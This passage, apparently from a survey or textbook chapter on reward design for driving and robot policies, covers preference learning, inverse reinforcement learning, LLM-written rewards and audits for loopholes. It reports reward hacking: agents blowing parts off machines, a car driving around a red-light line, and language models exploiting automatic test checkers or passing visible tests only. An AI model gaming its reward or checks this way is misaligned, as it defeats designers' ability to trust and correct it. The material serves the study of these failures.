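T_B + θ′ × S_B ≥ T_A + θ′ × S_A

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives

(θ′ − θ) × (S_B − S_A) ≥ 0

so S_B is at least as large as S_A. If nothing else changes, turning up a weight should never produce less of the style. When a tester sweeps the dial through its range and the average style total clearly falls somewhere, training has failed to find the best policy for at least one of those settings.

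The result doesn't guarantee that the style will increase. Distelzweig and colleagues' lane-alignment weight, for example, had almost no effect. The result also applies only to the quantity in the formula. By that measure, Sony's agents succeeded when asked to remove parts from machines, since they removed about twice as many as in other styles. But the reward counted destroyed parts as removed, and the agents learned to blow them off with explosives, several at a time. Other quantities can change in any direction, as comfort did when the speed limit fell. A useful test therefore measures collisions, comfort and task success at every setting, along with the quantity the setting is meant to change.

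Policies usually handle settings between the trained ones more easily than new combinations, because random draws from a continuous range cover the interior well. In the 10% of fights with independent draws, the chance that 16 of the 18 weights were all close to zero was about 1 in 10¹⁶, so Sony's agents had practically never trained with exactly two active styles. Capobianco and colleagues tested all 16 sensible pairings of a weapon or trap with a kind of damage. The requested weapon or trap did the most damage in 15 pairings, and the requested kind of damage ranked first in 12. In the remaining cases, the requested option ranked second. They also changed styles in the middle of a fight, which never happened in training, and the agents switched weapons within about 0.7 seconds on average.

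New situations can affect task performance more than style. When the policy fought two Thunderjaws at once instead of one, the share of damage done in the requested style fell only from 77% to 69%, but the win rate fell from 75% to 23%. Measuring only style would have missed most of that decline.

Even a setting inside the trained ranges can be rare in training. Distelzweig and colleagues' cautious driver has seven of its ten inputs at the top of their ranges. If the inputs are drawn independently, all seven fall in their top tenth once in ten million draws, so about a billion short training drives would include roughly a hundred near the cautious setting. The network has to learn most of that style from less extreme examples. In *Gran Turismo*, Capobianco and colleagues avoided this by training on wider ranges than they later used, so the strongest setting they offered was not at the edge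 of the trained ranges. They warn that control is reliable only within the trained region. Software that accepts a user's request should therefore refuse values outside that region, and a designer who offers an extreme profile should draw similar weights more often in training.

### Profiles in cars on sale

Carmakers already offer a choice of driving style. By late 2025, Tesla's supervised driving software let the driver choose among presets ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Presets closer to "Mad Max" drove faster and changed lanes more often. Such presets do not require reward conditioning. A company could write a planner by hand and give each preset its own target speed and threshold for changing lanes, or it could train a separate policy for each preset.

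The checks on behavior apply in every case, because they require only driving the car at each setting and measuring what it does. They are much easier with a handful of presets than with ten continuous dials, since a maker can test every preset. A maker should also decide which weights a customer may change. Distelzweig and colleagues' aggressive driver, for example, has a collision penalty that is a tenth of the normal one, not counting the part for speed. That is useful for filling a simulation with reckless traffic, but no passenger should be able to select it, because the people in other cars have no say in the setting.

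## Learning the preferred style from people

Each setting that a user can adjust belongs to a formula that a designer wrote. Software can instead infer what people want from how they drive, which of two rides they choose, what they say, or a reward that a designer wrote for other circumstances. Each of these methods saves some writing, but the designer still has to do part of the work.

### Watching someone drive

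*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For Abbeel and Ng, that reward is a set of weights on features that the designer has listed, so the return of a drive is the weighted sum of its feature totals. If a policy's average totals match the demonstrator's, its return matches too, whatever the weights are. The software can therefore copy a style without finding the true weights:

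1. Start with any policy and record its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Train the best policy for those weights and record its totals.
4. Repeat until the margin is negligible.

At that point, for any weights the demonstrator might have, the collection contains a policy that does almost as well as the demonstrator. Nobody knows the demonstrator's actual weights, so someone has to look at the policies and pick one. The software can also mix them by drawing one at random before each drive. A mixture matches the demonstrator's totals only on average, so it could copy a moderate driver by being timid on some drives and reckless on others.

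In the simulated highway test, the car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or onto the verge on either side. The 15 features covered only the car's lane and the nearest other car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and after 30 rounds the researchers chose a policy for each style by inspection. All five policies resembled their demonstrations. In the "nice" style, for example, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the policy 60.4%, with practically no collisions.

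The recovered weights are less reliable than the driving. In one of the nastier styles, the demonstrator drove on the right-hand verge and returned to the road only to hit cars in the right lane.

| Feature | Demonstrator | Learned policy | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 6.0% of the time | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Right lane | 29.1% | 26.7% | 0.059 |
| Right-hand verge | 70.6% | 73.3% | 0.056 |

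The demonstrator spent most of the time on the verge, and the policy copied this driving well, yet the weights put the right lane slightly above the verge. Abbeel and Ng guarantee the policy's performance but not the weights. Many rewards fit the same driving, so behaviour alone can't determine the weights. A reward of zero everywhere fits any driving, because it makes every policy equally good. A designer who wants to reuse the weights on another road, or to let a passenger adjust them, can't assume that they reflect the demonstrator's preferences.

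The designer still has to choose the features. This list contains nothing about speed or jerk, so the software could not learn from demonstrations that a driver dislikes abrupt braking. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss from missing features is limited by how much those features matter to the demonstrator, so the loss can still be large if they matter a great deal.

The result is also hard to check. The researchers never wrote down a true reward for the five driving styles, so they could not score the policies against one. They could do this in a separate grid world, where they had set the reward themselves. A few demonstrations were enough there to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than direct imitation needed.

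### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

Copying a driver makes sense only if that driver would enjoy being driven the same way. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: their own, a defensive one, an aggressive one and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings because people in a pilot study had recognised their own clumsy braking.

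The researchers scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. The difference in defensiveness was statistically clear on only two of the four tasks. On another, several participants had left more room than even the defensive car did, so the style they preferred was less defensive than their own.

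Most participants believed they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the ride they thought was most like their driving, but 46% to 67% failed to identify which ride was theirs. The defensiveness of the style participants thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their actual style. One participant complained during a replay of their own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

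The sample was small and young, and the statistical test treated each person's choices on several tasks as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The simulator also didn't move, so passengers could see hard braking but not feel it. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about learning passengers' preferences from their own driving. In a later survey of 352 people, most wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they said they drove themselves. That agrees with the simulator study, but the survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, which the simulator study gives reason to doubt.

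Newer studies tend to measure whether a ride matches a request, which is a narrower question than whether people would want to be in the car. *From Words to Wheels* (2024) describes a system that turns remarks such as "I'm going to be late for the train" into a driving style. Ten licensed drivers judged 1,000 driving events, and in 72% of them they found that the system's style matched the command better than a standard car-following model did. In *Drive My Way* (2026), people judged whether the driving in short clips looked conservative, neutral or aggressive, as instructed. The paper's system matched the instructions better than two earlier ones.

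*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses three formulas in place of real passengers. One, "Bob", scores each moment as his speed minus the sum of twice the forward acceleration, three times the sideways acceleration and four times his motion sickness. Another, "Zoey", has a preference that changes abruptly at a threshold, to test whether a smooth weighted sum can handle it. With invented passengers, the researchers can check their results against a true preference, but they can't learn what real passengers want.

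### Choosing between two rides

People who can't demonstrate the ride they want may still recognise it. Software can show them pairs of short clips, ask which they prefer, and look for a reward that makes their choices likely. It usually assumes a logistic choice model:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(return of B − return of A))

When two clips have equal returns, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one clip's return is 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95%. The model therefore allows for people sometimes choosing the worse clip, mostly when the returns are close.

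Suppose two five-second clips show a car slowing down behind a queue. The reward is half a point per metre travelled, minus an unknown weight w times the squared jerk.

| Clip | Distance | Total squared jerk | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, brakes early and smoothly | 30 m | 2 | 15 − 2w |
| B, brakes late and abruptly | 36 m | 10 | 18 − 10w |

A's lead is 8w − 3. With w = 0.25, A trails by 1 point and a passenger should choose it 27% of the time. With w = 0.5, A leads by 1 point and a passenger should choose it 73% of the time. A single choice of A therefore multiplies the odds of the larger weight over the smaller one by 2.7. If passengers choose A in eight of ten such comparisons, the best-fitting lead is ln(8/2), about 1.39, which gives a weight of 0.55. If they choose A every time, the fit keeps improving as w grows, so the data put no upper limit on the weight. To avoid this, the designer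 needs pairs that passengers find hard to choose between.

The calculation assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip begins and ends. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because only the second has been penalised so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

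They propose that people choose the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible. If chance plays no part in what happens next, it is

regret = best return possible from the start − (rewards in the clip + best return possible from the end)

With w = 0.25, the rewards in the braking clips add up to 14.5 for A and 15.5 for B. Suppose the best possible return from the start is 25. Clip A ends with plenty of room, and its best continuation adds 10. Clip B ends close to the queue, and its best continuation adds 7. The regrets are therefore 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, so the model predicts that passengers choose A 88% of the time. A model based on summed rewards would need a much larger w to fit the same choices. That would overstate how much passengers dislike jerk, because they were partly worried about the gap.

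To compare the summed-reward and regret models, Knox and colleagues had people judge clips of a delivery van on a grid of roads. They first taught participants the reward, which was $50 for arriving, minus $50 for hitting a sheep, and small amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. After the researchers removed participants who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained. The usual measure of fit is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the choice people made, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. This means the summed-reward model gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The advantage is modest, but the regret model also led to policies that scored better on the true reward.

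The researchers could measure that only because they had taught everyone the reward beforehand. For a passenger who dislikes late braking, there is no known reward to check the result against.

Summed reward has another weakness. Adding the same amount to the reward at every time step leaves the difference between two equally long clips unchanged, so that amount can't be inferred from people's choices, even though it can change what the robot should do. For example, a car that loses a point for every second before it arrives should hurry, but if two points are added per second, it does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model avoids this problem, because with unlimited data generated by the model itself, it recovers a reward that has the same best policies as the true one.

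Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model assumes people know how the world works. They describe someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. Software that models the grid correctly, and assumes the person does too, will infer a large reward on the left.

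Their alternative scores a clip by its rewards plus the person's own estimate of what will follow, and learns both from the person's choices. They prove that if those choices reflect a consistent expectation of the future, even a wrong one, the learned reward ranks whole futures as the person would. For the braking car, this could separate a dislike of small gaps from a mistaken belief that the car can't stop in time. The designer would still have to decide what to do about the mistaken belief, because a passenger who is wrongly afraid still has an unpleasant ride.

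### A language model as the judge

Comparisons take people's time, so some researchers have a language model make them. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The language model compares numerical records of two runs and judges separately which follows the commanded speed better, which is more stable and which is smoother. A neural network learns a score for each criterion from these judgements, and the reward comes from a weighted sum of the scores.

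Asking separate questions made the judgements more accurate. When asked one overall question, the language model agreed with a hand-written expert reward on 63% of pairs. When asked separate questions, it agreed with the corresponding parts of that reward on 88% for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. On flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles, policies trained this way followed speed commands about as well as, or better than, those trained on the expert reward.

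The designers still specify a good deal by hand. The prompt for smoothness asks for less stumbling and for smaller differences between actions, which is the usual penalty put into words. The designers also set the weights to 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness, and raise the smoothness weight to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. They report that the exact values matter little as long as speed and stability count for more than smoothness.

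The robot's reward at each step is the change in the weighted score since the previous step. Because this reward leaves out the discount rate, as the running humanoid's posture hints did, the changes don't cancel completely. A small reward for the score itself remains, so in an endless run this reward ranks policies exactly as rewarding the score would. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that training went much worse without these changes in the reward. The benefit must therefore come from easier learning or from how attempts end, rather than from a better statement of what people want.

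The expert reward also served as the standard for judging the language model, and nobody asked people whether they liked the robot's walk. Agreement with the expert reward shows that the language model can replace a formula engineers already have.

### Asking for a style in words

A person being helped by a robot would probably rather say "more gently than before" than compare pairs of clips. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz et al., 2026) presents a system for such requests that uses no reward. It learns from demonstrations of one task in different styles. A neural network assigns each demonstration a single number, and is trained to make the distances between these numbers proportional to the differences between the motions. The policy takes the number as an input, so changing the number adjusts the style.

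A language model then sets the dial. It receives the range, the current value, and descriptions of the two extremes, such as a firm wipe and a gentle one. It is instructed to move the dial by 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30–40% for "much more". For example, if the dial runs from 0 (gentlest) to 1 (firmest) and is at 0.7, a request for a slightly gentler wipe should move it to between 0.5 and 0.6.

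Robledo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm wiping a table, using 30 demonstrations, and on a real arm helping a person fold a T-shirt, using 15. When the prompt repeatedly asked for a slightly looser fold, the folds became progressively looser. Systems that fed the words directly to the policy soon began repeating the same fold. On single requests, those systems performed nearly as well as this method only if every style in the training data had a written description, whereas this method needs descriptions of only the two extremes.

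The single number can't represent "firmly but slowly", which involves two preferences. The designers also chose what varied between the demonstrations. In the wiping task, the arm's height varied, which determines the pressure on the table, and the researchers scored success by the gripper's position. Another language model wrote all the test requests, so the tests don't show how the system handles people's vaguer requests.

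Words can also fill a gap in the list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot carrying coffee whose user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover this concern. If they don't, it writes code for a new feature, such as the distance to the laptop. It may then broaden that feature to all electronics, and it removes features that seem irrelevant. The robot learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.

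Twelve people corrected a simulated arm this way and rated the method higher than one that could only add features. But the researchers had chosen the right behaviour in advance and shown it to the participants, so there was a true reward to score against. The method relies on the language model's common sense, so it handles unusual personal preferences poorly. It also doesn't use the information a correction contains about weights. For example, someone who says "Stay even further away from the laptop" wants the robot to give more weight to a feature it already has.

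### Rewards written by a language model

Language models can also write the reward formula itself. In the approach Eureka popularized in 2023, a language model writes reward code from a task description, software trains a policy on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) extends this to the robot's inputs. Its program, LIMEN, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 30 candidates one after another, each based on an earlier one and on training feedback.

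One task was to keep a simulated four-legged robot within 10 centimetres of its place, on average, despite sideways pushes. The other was to make a robot arm follow a moving point to within 2 centimetres. When the researchers retrained the best candidates with ten new seeds, the success rates were 48% on the first task and 45% on the second. The same candidates had scored 55% and 67% during the search, with three seeds each, so part of their lead had been luck. Revising only the reward did better on the arm task, at 70%. Feedback made a large difference, as 30 candidates written independently without it averaged 21.5% on the first task and 10.9% on the second.

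The search needs a trustworthy measure of success to choose between candidates, which Jaswal and colleagues name as a limitation. A designer can write such a measure in a line for balance or tracking, but a measure of gentleness would already be most of what the designer was looking for. The rewards that the program found for robots often included smoothness penalties, but the success measures did not assess smoothness. A penalty improved a candidate's chances only if it helped the robot stay upright or on target, so a candidate without the penalty would have won if jerky motion had worked better.

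### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who has already written a reward has revealed something about what they want, even if the formula is incomplete. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced *inverse reward design* in 2017 to make use of this. The method assumes that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, which fits the usual practice of adjusting weights until the robot looks right. It then works backwards to the rewards that the designer might really have meant:

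probability of writing this reward, given the true one ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

The number β measures how reliably designers choose well. Combining the formula with an initial estimate of how likely each possible reward is to be the true one gives an updated probability for each.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot hand that stacks wooden blocks in a workshop. The reward penalises hard impacts and gives touching glass a weight of zero, because the workshop contains no glass. The impact penalty makes the hand work more slowly, which a designer who didn't care about impacts would probably not have accepted, so the penalty is good evidence that impacts matter. The zero weight for glass doesn't change how likely true weights of 0, −1 and −10 are, because all three would have led to the same behaviour in the workshop.

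When the hand moves to a kitchen, it could gain 2 points by taking a shortcut that brushes against a wine glass. The written reward, taken literally, favours the shortcut. If the three weights are equally likely, their average is about −3.7, which outweighs the 2-point gain, so the hand should go round. A hand that plans for the worst case, −10, should go round even if that weight is very unlikely.

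The same reasoning would keep the hand away from a curtain, a sponge and anything else the workshop lacked. Without further information, the method can't distinguish harmless new objects from fragile ones, so the designer has to decide how cautious the robot should be or let it ask. The method also needs a feature that distinguishes glass from wood. If the sensors report both as "object", the method can't detect that the wine glass is new, and the hand will treat it as another block.

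Finally, the method requires information about which situations the designer had in mind, but the survey of driving rewards found that designers seldom write down the whole training problem.

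## Loopholes in trained policies and the limits of written objectives

Someone has to check the trained policy for loopholes, whether a person or a program wrote the reward. A loophole raises the return by definition, so the total return cannot reveal it.

Designers auditing a policy therefore have to check more than the total reward. They log every term separately and keep any hints apart from the true reward. Knox recommends plotting the true return and the return with hints together, since the return with hints can keep rising while the true return falls. Designers should also log quantities that the reward leaves out and include places not used for tuning in their tests.

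*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares Eureka with similar programs that use a language model to write the reward. One of the resulting policies scratched a simulated patient's itch in Assistax, a benchmark of care tasks with a preferred range of touch force. The policy scored well on the task reward but poorly on the patient's preferences, and at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The preference score doesn't reveal how excessive that force was, because its bell-shaped formula gives almost nothing for either 8 newtons or 3,000. Logging the largest force in each attempt would show the difference.

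Watching videos is a weak substitute for such a log. Two of the researchers rated clips for whether the robot had done its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks, where success depends on forces that a camera doesn't show. Videos are better for spotting strange movement. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much without any training, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward.

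It is hard to guess which test environments will expose a fault in a reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes software that searches for test roads that expose such faults while a designer is still revising a driving reward. One road it found had only two human drivers, but the car crashed there. A designer who picked test roads by how difficult they looked would probably have skipped it. In tests with simulated designers, the search led to better rewards than choosing roads at random or by difficulty.

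### A car that drove around the red light

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a study from Tartu, includes an unusually detailed audit. The researchers trained two policies on a map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, then tested them in CARLA, which has different roads and its own definitions of traffic offences. The policy that was better at avoiding collisions did so about as well as Gigaflow, the much larger system the researchers were trying to reproduce. But it committed far more red-light and stop-sign violations than Gigaflow, so the researchers watched recordings of the violations.

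In the training simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection, and a car is penalised if it touches the line while the light is red. In about 84% of the 110 red-light violations in the CARLA test, the car had crossed the line legally before the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes, but the training penalty does not.

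The other 16%, or about 18 violations, exploited a loophole. The line covers only the lane that enters the intersection, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through the red light without a penalty. A log of red-light penalties would have missed these violations, but tracking time spent in the oncoming lane would have revealed them.

The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red. This would close the loophole, but a simple version would also penalise a car that had entered on green and was still clearing the intersection. The formula has to depend on when the car entered, and the simulator and the test have to use the same definition of entering.

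The stop-sign violations have a different cause. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers treated every line as a yield sign and gave no penalty for crossing one. They hoped that cars would learn to give way simply to avoid collisions.

| What happened | Share of 117 stop-sign violations |
|---|---|
| The car had no other vehicle to give way to | 62% |
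| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car failed to stop and created danger | 14% |

To test whether the policy used the lines, the researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a line in front of it. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers repeated the encounters with the lines hidden from the policy, only one had a different outcome. The policy evidently used position and speed to determine which car went first. This works among copies of one policy, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

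Designers could easily test any rule they believe a policy has learned by hiding an input and checking whether the behaviour changes. The policy did learn another rule without a specific reward for it, moving into the correct lane before turning in 127 of 128 trials. At crosswalks, the car stopped in 39% of trials when a pedestrian stood waiting. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and cut in front in 15%.

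The researchers also checked whether the randomly drawn reward weights had changed the driving as intended. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no difference. Pairs in which both cars had collision penalties in the lowest tenth of the range made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. About half of all collisions involved at least one such car, though only about a fifth of pairs would include one if the penalties were drawn independently. A high collision penalty therefore gave a car limited protection from cars with low penalties.

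### Rewards that fit only one way of training

Many designers would respond to such findings by adjusting the reward and training again. Knox and colleagues had earlier objected that this ties the reward to one learning algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested the objection on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An attempt lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

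Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the scores the agents accumulated during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. A reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. On a correlation scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones, changing the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8 gave 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. With 107 rewards and four learning algorithms, five of the six pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, and the remaining pair reached 0.25.

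They also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the same task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards made the right policy optimal. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. This supports the assumption in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) that a written reward is reliable evidence only for the situations its designer had in mind.

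The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation is without adding up the rewards over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. The order looks sensible, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy is never to eat. On a lucky trip, the agent walks to the food without becoming thirsty (9 × 0.3), eats for about ten steps (10 × 1) and walks back hungry and thirsty (9 × −1). It earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while staying at the water and drinking earns up to 0.3 per step. For the same reason, a robot that earns a little reward for every moment of calm posture could learn to stand still.

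Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Of these, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms than the one they submitted. One participant rejected a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted a reward that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

All of this comes from a single toy task in which the true score is easy to count. Booth and colleagues point out that their method wouldn't work where the score is hard to define, as it is for comfort. More recent evidence from larger tasks supports the same conclusion, though. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 choices in automated reward design, such as how to summarise feedback and which candidates to keep. Only four clearly helped across tasks and methods, and many ideas that seemed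 promising in one setting made no consistent difference in others.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure for checking a reward without relying on any one algorithm. It compares a person's ranking of different behaviors with the ranking the reward gives them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from tuning rewards to learning them. The check is only as reliable as the person's rankings, and people who misjudge their own driving style may also misjudge what they want from a ride.

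### When a more capable policy does worse

A policy that passes an audit can still fail after an upgrade. Experiments published in 2022 varied the size of an agent's network, the precision of its actions, the accuracy of its observations and the length of its training, all of which can make it more capable. More capable agents often earned more of the written reward but less of the true one. Sometimes an agent switched abruptly to a different kind of behaviour once its capability passed a threshold.

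In one of the traffic tasks, a learned policy controlled a car that was merging onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. For example, if nine cars are travelling at 25 m/s and a tenth merges, all ten might slow to 20 m/s. If the tenth stops on the ramp instead, the other nine keep their speed and the average across all ten is 22.5 m/s. Small networks merged, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which raised the average speed and left one car stuck.

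The designer could not have seen the problem in the small network's driving, because that network had not yet found the better-scoring behaviour. The same researchers therefore proposed detecting anomalous policies by comparing them with trusted ones. A designer can also see the problem before training by computing both averages on paper.

Recent studies of language models suggest that greater capability can make exploitation more or less likely. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold similar to the earlier ones. In one programming environment, models exploited flaws in the automatic checker only above a certain size, and only once they could predict, when asked, what the checker would accept. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted simple grid worlds to text and found that exploitation persisted in models of up to 14 billion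 parameters. Changing prompts, encouraging exploration and assigning credit more precisely didn't remove it.

*SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, found that stronger programming models cheat less by its measure, which is the gap between a program's score on tests the model can see and its score on hidden ones. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but the gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. Skill may explain part of this, since a weak model that can't build the whole program may still satisfy the visible tests one by one, and a stronger model has less need to.

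The Tartu study fits this less gloomy picture. Gigaflow's network is about ten times as large as the Tartu network and committed very few red-light violations, although the Tartu researchers believe its reward for traffic lights was very similar. Its maps and training also differed, so size may not be the reason. The researchers suggest training a larger network for longer to improve their policy. If they do, they will have to repeat the whole audit, because the larger policy could stop exploiting the old loophole and start exploiting another.

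### What happens to the attributes left out

Writing a reward formula carefully cannot remove every possible loophole. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a written reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. The paper proves that, when all policies are possible, this holds only if both rewards rank policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. Any real simplification therefore leaves some pair of policies in the wrong order, which matters in practice only if training reaches them.

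When the objective is incomplete, this becomes more likely the longer training goes on. The theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, discussed at the start, shows that optimisation ends with every omitted attribute at its minimum. Their paper also describes the earlier stages, when the results can look encouraging. Suppose a car has two attributes, speed and comfort, and its passengers value their sum. Physics limits the car to speed² + comfort² = 100, so more of one means less of the other. The reward includes only speed.

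| Speed | Comfort | Value to passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the passengers gain, because a slow car can become much faster with little loss of comfort. Past the middle row, the loss of comfort outweighs each further gain in speed, and the passengers end up worse off than when they started. A designer who tests the policy early will see only the improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a content-recommendation example with four attributes, whichever two the objective included.

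They also worked out when the final loss becomes certain and arbitrarily large. The trade-offs must worsen, as in the table, so that pushing far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. If a car cannot brake harder than 2 m/s², comfort can fall only so far, which limits the loss. Hard limits are therefore useful even when the reward is incomplete.

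*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists limiting how strongly a system optimises as one proposed remedy for a misspecified objective. In the table, this would mean stopping near the middle row. But the designer has to measure comfort to find that row, and can then add comfort to the reward as well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the objective at regular intervals. Each time, a person looks at the current state and rewards the attributes that bring the most value for the resources they use. In the example, a unit of resource raises speed by 1/(2 × speed) or comfort by 1/(2 × comfort). At the top of the table these are 0.25 and 0.05, so the reward should favour speed. In the fourth row they are 0.06 and 0.11, so it should favour comfort. Each revision improves the outcome as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the intervals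 between revisions, and doesn't prevent people from revising its objective.

This gives some theoretical support to revising a reward after watching the robot, as long as the revision moves the objective towards what people value. Adding a comfort term because passengers disliked the ride does that, but changing a weight because one algorithm learned poorly does not.

### Penalties for side effects

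Revision works only for attributes that somebody notices. Penalising the robot for changing anything it doesn't need to change might protect things that nobody thought to list. Researchers call this limiting the robot's impact. "Impact" here has a much broader meaning than the jump in force that the hand's penalty measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe one version that penalises the difference between the likely states of the world and those that would have followed if the robot had never existed.

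In their model, the idea works if the robot can keep every unmentioned attribute exactly constant, because any gain in the written objective is then a real gain. But this constraint can also rule out improvements. In the two-attribute car example, the car cannot go faster than 2 with comfort fixed at 9.8, so it stays as it is and its passengers never reach the better mixture of speed and comfort.

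A penalty has a similar problem, because useful work also changes the world. Suppose the robot that moves a box past a vase earns 1 for delivering the box, loses 0.1 for the extra time if it goes round the vase, and loses w for every object it displaces, including the box.

- Going round the vase returns 0.9 − w.
- Knocking it over returns 1 − 2w.
- Doing nothing returns 0.

The robot spares the vase if the penalty weight w is above 0.1 and does its task if w is below 0.9, so any weight between those values works. Suppose the robot must instead clear 20 dishes from a table for the same total reward. The careful route then returns 0.9 − 20w and the careless one 1 − 21w. The robot still prefers the careful route only if w is above 0.1, but it stops working once w reaches about 0.048, so no single weight gets the dishes cleared and protects the vase. The designer could exempt the dishes, but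 that requires a list of what the robot may touch, and the penalty was supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

The robot hand that stopped touching the block could have earned more reward with better training. But a robot that does nothing because the side-effect penalty is high has already found the best policy under its reward, so adding a curiosity bonus or phasing in the penalty gradually won't help.

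Extreme caution has a similar result in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. If a robot might ruin an attribute its objective omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, switching the robot off immediately gives the best worst case. They avoid this conclusion only by assuming that the robot never sacrifices an attribute unless doing so serves its objective.

### What a sum of step rewards cannot express

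Some instructions are hard to express as reward terms even when the designer knows exactly what they mean. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), use the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The robot must keep that option open, but it doesn't have to go back. This is hard to capture in an ordinary reward, which depends on where the robot is and what it does, because the instruction is about what the robot could do next.

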